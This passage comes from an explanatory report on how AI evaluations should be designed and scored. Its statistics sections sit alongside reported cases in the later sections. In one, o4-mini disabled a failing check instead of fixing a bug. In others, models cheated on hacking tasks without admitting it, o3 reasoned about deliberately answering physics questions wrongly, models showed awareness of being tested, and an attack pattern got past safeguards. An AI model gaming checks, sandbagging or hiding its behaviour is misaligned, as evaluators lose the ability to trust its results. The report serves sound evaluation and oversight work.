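- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until she has finished tuning and then uses for the reported score.

Our evaluator might set aside 4 programs for exploring, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final run. She can then try as many wordings as she likes on the 72. If the best one scored well only by luck, its score on the 24 will fall back to 50% on average. If a wording actually helps, for instance by making the task clearer, the improvement will tend to show on the 24 as well.

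Scoring on only 24 programs makes the result less precise. Each program is worth more than four percentage points, so two lucky answers raise the score by more than eight. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. An evaluator with 5,000 items could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final run. An evaluator with 100 items can't make both sets large, and one reasonable response is to try fewer prompts and tune on fewer items.

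A standard should therefore require that the sets not overlap, that the evaluator fix the split before tuning, and that the evaluator record every run on the evaluation set, rather than base the requirement on the percentages. An auditor could verify all three if the records are complete. This would be harder with a public benchmark, because the evaluator, or the developer who trained the model, may have seen the supposedly untouched items long before the test began.

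### Checking a judge against people

An ordinary program can easily score some answers. If the model only has to give the line number of the flaw, the program compares that number with the correct one. If the model has to explain the flaw, grading requires reading the explanation. Evaluators increasingly give this work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against written criteria. A judge can grade thousands of answers quickly, but it can also repeat the same mistake across them.

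DualChem gives some evidence for this worry. FedScoop reports that Scale compared models' ratings of how serious the dual-use risk in a question was with experts' ratings, and found significant variation. Rating a question's risk is a different task from grading an answer, but both require expert judgement that a model may not share.

The Network therefore asks evaluators to validate the judge against human grades on a representative sample, and suggests computing how well the graders agree. It doesn't specify a formula or a pass mark. The choice of formula matters, as a worked example shows. Suppose experts and the judge both grade the same 100 explanations of flaws:

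| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Experts: wrong | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 16 + 68 = 84 explanations, or 84%. That is only 4 percentage points more than the 80% agreement a judge would reach by marking every explanation wrong without reading it.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this using the rate at which two graders would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rates of "correct" and "wrong". Here both would say "correct" in 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6% of cases and "wrong" in 0.80 × 0.72 = 57.6%, for a total of 63.2%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so here it is (0.84 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the judge that marks everything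 wrong gets 0.

The table also shows that the judge errs toward accepting explanations. It accepts 28 where the experts accept 20, so a model that should score 20% would score 28%. An evaluator can correct for this. If the judge accepts 30% of 1,000 similar answers, she can subtract the 8-point excess found in the sample and estimate that experts would accept 22%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network mentions.

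The correction works only if the sample resembles the rest of the answers. The sample should include every model in the comparison, because answers from one terse model wouldn't reveal a judge's bias toward long ones. At least two experts should grade the sample. If they agree with each other on only 85% of the explanations, a judge that agrees with them on 84% is doing about as well as a person could, and the written criteria probably need work. The Network also suggests using several judges. This can help, but two language models may agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace the human grades.

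### Small runs, complete logs and transcripts

Before the full run, the evaluator should try the test on a few items. If a mistake in her code cuts off every answer after 50 words, she can find it after five programs and avoid paying for the other 95. The Network advises alternating between small runs to debug and larger ones to confirm until everything works.

It also asks for full logs, one of the model doing the tasks and another of the judge grading them, because you can't tell from an average what went wrong. The evaluator also records the conditions of the run.

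| What the evaluator records | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Someone repeats the test on an updated or cheaper-running version and can't explain the different score |
| Exact version of the test code | A later bug fix changes the scoring, and nobody knows which results it affects |
| Prompts, settings and scoring rules | Another laboratory can't repeat the test |
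| Logs of the model and of the judge | A reader can't tell whether the model failed or the judge misgraded it |
| Purpose of each run | A practice run could pass for the final one, or a disappointing final run for practice |

These instructions would be the easiest to turn into requirements, because a record either exists or doesn't. The last one would let an auditor count how many times the evaluator ran the final test before reporting a result.

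Someone then has to read the transcripts, because scores can mislead. A model may appear to fail because it misunderstood the instructions, made a formatting error or refused to answer, and it may score high because it found the answers online. Smith reports that the NIST draft therefore treats whether to allow internet access during a test as a particularly consequential decision. If a model writes that it seems to be in a test, the Network wants evaluators to report this alongside the results. When there are too many transcripts to read, evaluators can use another language model to search them, but they should check its findings against human labels, as they would check a judge.

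The Network tells evaluators to read failed runs and odd results in particular. But an evaluator who reads only failures will mostly find errors that made the score too low, and each correction will raise it. Evaluators should also read a random sample of the successes with equal care.

Debugging also conflicts with the rule about untouched items. Suppose the evaluator reads the transcripts of the final run, notices that the model misread an instruction, rewrites the instruction and runs the 24 programs again. This repairs a fault but also tunes the prompt on the evaluation set. The Network asks her to document such problems and consider re-running the affected parts, but doesn't say how to distinguish repair from tuning. A standard could allow her to repeat a run after a technical failure, such as a lost connection, and require her to use new items, or at least report both scores, after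 any change to the prompt.

Another of the Network's checks needs more data than the Network allows for it. Providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, so the Network says evaluators should use the exploratory set to see whether their results roughly match scores published by developers or others. But that set may contain only five items. A model that is working properly and normally answers 80% of questions correctly will get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time. The tuning set would be much better for this check.

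### What the Network's document leaves out

All this advice applies to evaluators who run an existing automated test. The Network leaves out new tests, interpretation, red teaming, agents, studies of human uplift, expert assessment of professional skills, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Propensity matters because two models that are equally able to deceive users could get the same capability score even if one deceives them often and the other hardly ever does.

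For several of these subjects, the Network refers readers to other work, such as an example protocol for testing agents by the research organisation METR and suggestions for studies with human participants by the think tank RAND. It says many of its own practices also apply to agents. Our evaluator could follow every step correctly and get a sound score for finding flaws in 100 short programs, but the document doesn't specify how high that score must be before the claim about novices becomes doubtful.

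### Criticism of the NIST draft

Researchers at Princeton wrote the most detailed of the public criticisms. They praise the structure of AI 800-2 but argue that a test of accuracy leaves out reliability, which is fundamental in NIST's own risk framework. They divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, and can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

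Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time can differ in consistency. If the first always succeeds on the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three, a company can avoid giving it those three. If the second has a 70% chance on every task, it will complete any given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and nobody can predict which attempt will fail.

The Princeton University researchers base their argument on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, but failed when someone rephrased the same request. The researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer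 key distort some measures of reliability more than accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

The researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to vary the wording and conditions of tasks, and to ask agents how confident they are, which the draft doesn't mention. They describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and they are recommending their own framework. But their point about consistency doesn't depend on their data, because it follows from arithmetic.

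The importance of repeated runs depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision needs to know how often it fails and how badly. A government that tests for dangerous skills may care more about whether the model can succeed at all, since an attacker can try again. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from 500 different items than from 100 items run five times each. A standard could require repeated runs whenever the claim is about dependable performance, and let evaluators choose the number otherwise. The Network's document, published four months after the comment, recommends that evaluators make several attempts per item but balance the number against their budget. It cites the Princeton group's research only as further reading on agents.

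The National Fair Housing Alliance's letter points to a practical weakness in the advice on choosing a benchmark. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation that joined the letter, lists developing benchmarks for particular fields among its priorities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants equally may survey the public benchmarks as carefully as NIST and the Network ask and still find none that fits, in which case she has to build one.

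The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. It asks NIST to address evaluation for certification and the needs of readers without technical training. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, although it expects readers of evaluation reports to benefit too. Technical staff can work with advice to choose suitable settings and document the reasons, but a certifier needs two competent laboratories to reach the same verdict on the same model. The laboratories may disagree if each chooses its own prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule.

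## How should uncertainty in a test result be calculated?

Two laboratories can reach different conclusions from the same answers because there is more than one way to calculate the uncertainty in a score. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. But a score of 70% can estimate, as the true value, either how often the model is right on these particular items or how often it would be right on items of this kind.

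*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls accuracy on a fixed set of test items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider pool of items they represent "generalized accuracy". To repeat a test of benchmark accuracy, an evaluator runs the same items again, so only the model's answers vary. For generalized accuracy, she also draws new items, which may happen to be easier or harder. The interval for generalized accuracy must therefore be wider, because it covers variation in both the answers and the items.

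Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is sometimes what matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. But safety claims are usually about the wider class of tasks that the benchmark represents, since an attacker will not look only for the software flaws it includes.

### One score, three intervals

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, the model attempts each five times, and 70% of the 1,000 answers are correct. The correlation between attempts at the same item is 0.6, so a model that gets an item right once will probably get it right again.

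A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, differences between items account for 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126 of this variance, and differences between attempts at the same item account for the remaining 0.084. For n items and k attempts at each, the evaluator can calculate three standard errors and multiply each by 1.96 to get the half-width of a 95% interval.

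| What the evaluator assumes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers are independent | √[p(1 − p)/(nk)] = √(0.21/1,000) = 0.0145 | 70% ± 2.8 points |
| Only these 200 items matter | √[(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(nk)] = √(0.084/1,000) = 0.0092 | 70% ± 1.8 points |
| The items represent a wider class | √[ρp(1 − p)/n + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(nk)] = √(0.126/200 + 0.084/1,000) = 0.0267 | 70% ± 5.2 points |

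The first interval is too wide for these items and too narrow for the wider class. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent draws. For the wider class, the repetition multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

Suppose a safety rule requires the upper bound to stay below 75%. The model passes with the interval for these items only (71.8%) and with the mistaken interval (72.8%), but fails with the interval for the wider class (75.2%).

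Even "95% upper bound" is ambiguous. The intervals above leave a 2.5% risk of error at each end. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the top, which lowers the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645. This gives an upper bound of 74.4% for the wider class, so the model passes instead of failing. Both conventions are reasonable, so the rule has to specify which one to use.

More attempts at each item would reduce the uncertainty only slightly. If the score stayed at 70%, the evaluator would need 21 attempts at each of the 200 items, or 4,200 answers, to bring the upper bound of the two-sided interval below 75%. If she added 20 items instead, she would need only five attempts at each of the 220, or 1,100 answers.

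### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest form:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the item

The log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 0.85 has a 70% chance of answering an item of average difficulty (zero) correctly, and about a 24% chance on an item with a difficulty of 2. The generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, which lets the evaluator generalise to items outside the test. Defence testers apply the same method to days of testing. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in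 Test and Evaluation* explains that it can account for day-to-day changes in a system's performance and still generalise beyond the few days tested.

The NIST team tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, says that the GLMM gave much the same scores as simple averages but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who sees one model "significantly ahead" on a leaderboard therefore needs to know which kind of accuracy is being compared.

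The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the labels are wrong.

A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same problem but more from problem to problem. The worked example's ρ is therefore higher for the table problems, so an evaluator gains less from extra attempts and more from extra items on that task.

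The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed. The GLMM provides some ways to check them, and NIST says the GLMM's advantage holds when the model is well specified. If a developer meets a safety limit with the GLMM but not with the simpler formula, an auditor should check those assumptions before accepting the result.

### How many items does an evaluator need?

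Power analysis tells an evaluator, before she runs a test, how likely it is to detect a difference of a given size. Miller's formula for comparing models A and B on the same items is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/k + σ²_B/k) / δ²

Here δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' success rates varies from item to item. The σ² terms account for variation between attempts at the same item, and they shrink as k grows. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Miller assumes ω² is 1/9, ignores variation between attempts, and finds that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 items. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

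The next table applies the formula to two models like the one in the worked example, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their success rates on the same items.

| Difference to detect | Items needed, one attempt each | Items needed, five attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 2,560 | about 1,390 |
| 5 points | about 920 | about 500 |
| 10 points | about 230 | about 125 |

Repeated attempts help more when comparing two models on the same items than when measuring a single score, because much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out and variation between attempts makes up more of the remaining noise. To detect a three-point difference with five attempts per item, an evaluator needs about 1,390 items if both models answer the same ones, or about 2,490 for each model if they answer different ones. Wang measured both sources of noise across many benchmarks and more than 100,000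 pairs of models, and found that in paired comparisons, variation between attempts was typically larger than variation from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, he estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test with one attempt per item, but only by 2–4 points when the test is paired and results are averaged over repeated attempts.

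In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between attempts. They tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At a typical level of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply only to those 500 tasks, so even 36 runs can't establish that the better agent would also be better on other tasks.

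Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise but leaves some variation, and it can change the score. In the same study, one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that temperature.

A safety limit needs a power analysis too. With 220 items and five attempts at each, a model whose true accuracy is 70% would pass the 75% limit only about half the time, because half of all tests would give a score above 70%. To give this model an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 450 items.

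A developer that has to show its upper bound is below a limit therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test. A rule that required only "no significant uplift" would instead encourage small tests, since the easiest way to find nothing significant is to recruit very few participants. In the network example, the standard should require the upper bound on the novices' gain to stay below a stated margin.

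### Mean, best of k and worst case

Bjarnason and colleagues report the mean success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k), and the share solved on all k attempts. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

These figures can't be calculated from the mean alone. If that agent had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. In fact, it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

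Evaluators can estimate both measures more precisely by making more than k attempts. If an agent succeeds c times in m attempts at an item, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (best of k) is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. For three successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The estimated chance that all k succeed is C(c, k)/C(m, k), which is zero here because there were fewer than five successes.

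The right worst-case figure depends on the purpose of the test. For an agent that issues refunds, it is how often all five attempts succeed, while for a dangerous skill it is the best result in five attempts. "Worst case" can also mean the lowest score among groups of items, such as languages. A standard can reasonably require this score, because a safeguard can have a high average and still barely work in one language. But the lowest score is partly bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of ten languages, and the evaluator asks 20 independent questions in each, the lowest of the ten scores will average roughly 54%. The evaluator should therefore report an interval that accounts for having picked the lowest score, or test that language again with new items.

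### Few items, related items and hand-picked items

The formulas in the worked example rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts this for benchmarks with thousands of items but argues that the resulting intervals are usually too narrow for small benchmarks. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

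The error is worst near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. If a model solves none of 20 attack tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of 0% ± 0, as if the model were certain to fail every such task. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Both put the upper bound at about 16% here, so the model could still succeed on nearly one such task in six.

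The Wilson interval assumes independent answers, so an evaluator using it can't count 1,000 repeated answers as 1,000 items. For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was accurate across different sample sizes. Their test somewhat favoured this model, because they also used it to simulate the data.

Test items can also be related to one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only about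 half the time.

The remedy uses the same multiplier as the worked example, but replaces the number of attempts with the number of variants, and ρ with the correlation within a template. Qiu estimated the correlation from other questions, and the widened intervals contained the true average score 93–98% of the time. The same adjustment failed for best of 16 attempts. On the two tests with the fewest templates, the intervals contained the true value only 85% and 76% of the time. People writing a standard therefore can't assume that an interval method that works for the mean also works for best of k.

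No formula can correct for items that don't represent the class. Miller assumes that the items are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population, but benchmark writers usually choose items that are easy to grade, available or hard for current models. If the flaws in real software differ in kind from those in the benchmark, the model's accuracy on them could lie far outside 70% ± 5.2, and a GLMM would not prevent this. Adding items doesn't remove a systematic grading error either. The LLM judge that scored eight points too high would still do so after 20,000 items. An evaluator who can't defend her items as a reasonable sample should report benchmark accuracy and argue separately for any broader claim.

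### What to fix before the test

The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to report uncertainty with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent). It doesn't tell them to state whether the interval is for the benchmark or for the wider class, so an evaluator could follow this advice and report either ± 1.8 or ± 5.2.

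For any test that decides whether a model passes, a standard should require a preregistered plan, dated before the first scored answer. The plan should settle four things:

- **The estimand**, meaning the exact quantity to be estimated. An example is "the chance that a single attempt finds the flaw, averaged over flaws of the defined type", with a description of how the items were chosen.
- **The interval method**, including the confidence level, whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided, and how it treats repeated attempts and related items.
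- **The decision rule**, including what happens when the limit lies inside the interval. In the worked example the interval for the wider class runs from 64.8% to 75.2%, so the test has shown neither that the model is below 75% nor that it is above.
- **Stopping and exclusions**, meaning when testing ends, which answers the evaluator may discard and how she scores an answer obtained by cheating.

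Without such a plan, an evaluator who gets an upper bound of 75.2% can switch to a one-sided bound or add 20 items, and either choice would have been legitimate if made before seeing the result. Checking repeatedly also raises the chance of wrongly passing a model. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 75%, an evaluator who checks the two-sided interval once will wrongly pass it about 2.5% of the time. If she checks after each of five equal batches of items and stops as soon as the model passes, the risk rises to roughly 7%. She can plan for several checks by using a stricter bound at each one to limit the overall risk.

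The evaluator should choose the number of items and attempts, provided that she shows the power calculation, because costs and variation differ between tests. She can also choose her software and any additional analyses. However, the standard should name a default method for each common design. NIST maintains that no single formula suits every evaluation and that the evaluator should choose the method, which works for research but not for a score that determines whether a developer may release a model. The standard should let evaluators report a GLMM alongside the default, but use it for the verdict only if they had specified this in their plan.

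## What must be added for AI agents and for models that can game a test?

A preregistered plan specifies how to count right answers, on the assumption that a right answer means the model did the task. That assumption is less safe for an AI agent, a model that works in many steps, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An agent asked to break into a practice network may run out of budget halfway, refuse, find the solution on the internet or attack the scoring program instead. A standard for agents therefore needs extra rules about the setup, which successes and failures count, and what the agent may access or change while it works.

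### The score belongs to the model, the harness and the budget

The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory, control loop and retries. Suppose an agent has to find a password on one machine, use it on a second and copy a file from a third. If the harness deletes old text whenever the model's memory fills up, the agent may have lost the password by the time it needs it. A harness that condenses the earlier steps, which is called compaction, can preserve it. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used for hacking tests. The model was the same in both cases, so a report that gives a score for "GPT-5.5" without describing the harness is incomplete.

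The budget matters as much. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared seven models on two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added a similar amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. Raising the budget took no particular technical skill. This matters for the claim that a model can't help a novice attack a network, because a novice who can't write a better harness can still pay for a longer run.

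In *More compute, more capability*, AISI explains why small token budgets understate what agents can do. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One cyber range would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the leading models could complete hacking tasks 80% of the time if the tasks were roughly 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, or 14 hours long with 50 million. The past year's trend of progress was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

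More tokens don't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Evaluators can check whether scores have levelled off by plotting them against the token budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, and both AISI and OpenAI want reports to say so.

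OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. An agent that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. For example, if an agent breaks into a network in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a break-in will cost the attacker about $2,500 on average.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three claims that an evaluation can support, each with its own setup. The right-hand column applies them to the network example.

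| Claim | Setup it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | Can the agent take over the practice network at all? |
| Comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance | Does the new model get further than last year's? |
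| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand a given attacker | The strongest credible attack by that type of attacker, within a stated budget | Can a determined user get the model to help despite its safeguards? |

Testing models in the same harness, like giving them the same prompt, can support a comparison but may not show the most that either model can do. The choice of harness may also favor one developer. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as one option, but *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that developers' training can make models do worse in open-source harnesses. A model trained to work in Codex may therefore have an advantage there over a competitor's model. Using several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, is fairer if no single developer chooses them.

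Safeguard tests are the least settled of the three. AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5 with a list of malicious requests from OpenAI and found one attack pattern that worked on every request. They then built a harness that kept the attack going through long tasks. A tester who only typed in individual requests could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI also warns that a tester with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

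The evaluator therefore has to decide who the attacker is and how hard they should try, and there is no agreed method for either decision. ISO/IEC's document on red teaming is still in development, the international Network's guidance doesn't cover red teaming, and OpenAI asks for a defined budget but doesn't say how large. Two laboratories could both follow OpenAI's advice and reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguards because one attacked them for ten hours and the other for 500. Until there is an agreed method, evaluators who claim that safeguards "work" should report only what happened, for instance that five experts failed to get past them in 200 hours.

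A footnote in OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. A harness that lets an agent work longer may also change how it misbehaves, and an evaluator who tries hard enough to provoke a lie may learn very little about how often the model lies in ordinary use.

### Cheating

An agent can get a passing score without doing the task. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, found several cases of this in its own records in 2025. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a bug that made an internal check fail. It disabled the check instead, and the automatic tests passed.

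OpenAI calls this reward hacking and other evaluators call it cheating, but they define it differently. METR counts behaviour that improves the result by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken as a shortcut, including failed attempts. A standard would have to choose one definition before anyone could compare two evaluators' cheating rates.

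Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat on some of its hacking tasks, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods account for much of the difference between models.

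Cheating can greatly change a result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and METR disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published three values for the horizon at a 50% success rate:

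| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given; far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

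Each way of scoring runs with cheating depends on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the evaluator drops the 20 runs. Dropping them assumes the agent would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats on hard ones. After METR dropped the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

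Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who didn't get the work she asked for. But it is too lenient when the test is used to enforce a limit on dangerous abilities, because an agent that could have broken into a network properly, but found an easier way to score, will look less dangerous than it is. A standard should require the evaluator to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If she can't, she should report the result under each way of counting the cheating, and call the test inconclusive if the verdict depends on which one is used.

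The evaluator also has to find the cheating, and can't rely on asking the model. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore uses another language model to flag suspicious runs and has people review transcripts, but it still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

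Vague instructions make the problem worse. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that it hadn't forbidden models to search for published solutions to one set of hacking puzzles. On another benchmark, its rules were so broad that they seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do. CAISI now tries to state all the rules it means to enforce and no others. This would also help auditors, who can't judge whether an agent broke an unwritten rule.

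### Refusals, leaked answers and broken tasks

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. How to score the refusal depends on the claim being tested. In a test of safeguards, a refusal is usually the result the developer wants. For a customer comparing products, it is a failure, because the work didn't get done. In a test of capability, it is little evidence either way, and the evaluator should try the task again with safeguards off, as AISI does with some developers' filters. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report how many runs ended in refusal. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and fails 50, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

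Agents can look up answers during a test as well as remember them from training, so contamination can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the model. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking puzzle with the help of an online solution, and one in which o3 did. In two software-repair tasks, o3 looked up a later version of the program in which the bug was already fixed. An evaluator who finds such successes in the logs can easily disqualify them, then repeat the tasks with less internet access.

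Answers remembered from training are harder to detect, because individual runs may show no sign of them. Besides using private or new tasks, OpenAI recommends checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. If it can, the evaluator should stop treating the score as evidence of ability and test the model on new tasks of similar difficulty.

Some tasks are broken because a file is missing, the answer key is wrong, or the scoring program rejects a correct solution. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that caused one benchmark to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In their case study of an airline customer-service benchmark, task errors and ambiguities had reduced by nearly 50% the share of tasks that leading agents solved in all five attempts. Evaluators can catch many such faults by having a person or a program carry out the intended solution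 before testing any model. They should exclude a task that fails this check from every model's results, including those of models that passed it, until it is repaired.

### Models that hold back, and models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer some wrongly.

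To test for this, an evaluator can give a model similar tasks with and without a reason to do badly. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples with the threat and 0% of the comparison samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, one that checks whether its aims match its developer's.

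This contrast suggests that the threat revealed to the model that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a reason to answer correctly, whatever it would do elsewhere. But if the 99.6% and the 52% cover the same samples, the model must also have been right in at least 99% of the samples where it showed no clear suspicion. That is better evidence, although a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its assessments, summarises the result as no evidence of substantially higher risk than from earlier models, but omits the main reason for caution, which is that the model may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

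Less visible suspicion of a test isn't necessarily good news either. In a passage quoted by Forkast, Apollo said that GPT-5.6 Sol may be less aware of the test, or evaluators may be less able to see its awareness. Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness, because it reasons about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor. The evidence is suggestive, but a model can think about how someone will grade its work without hiding anything. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

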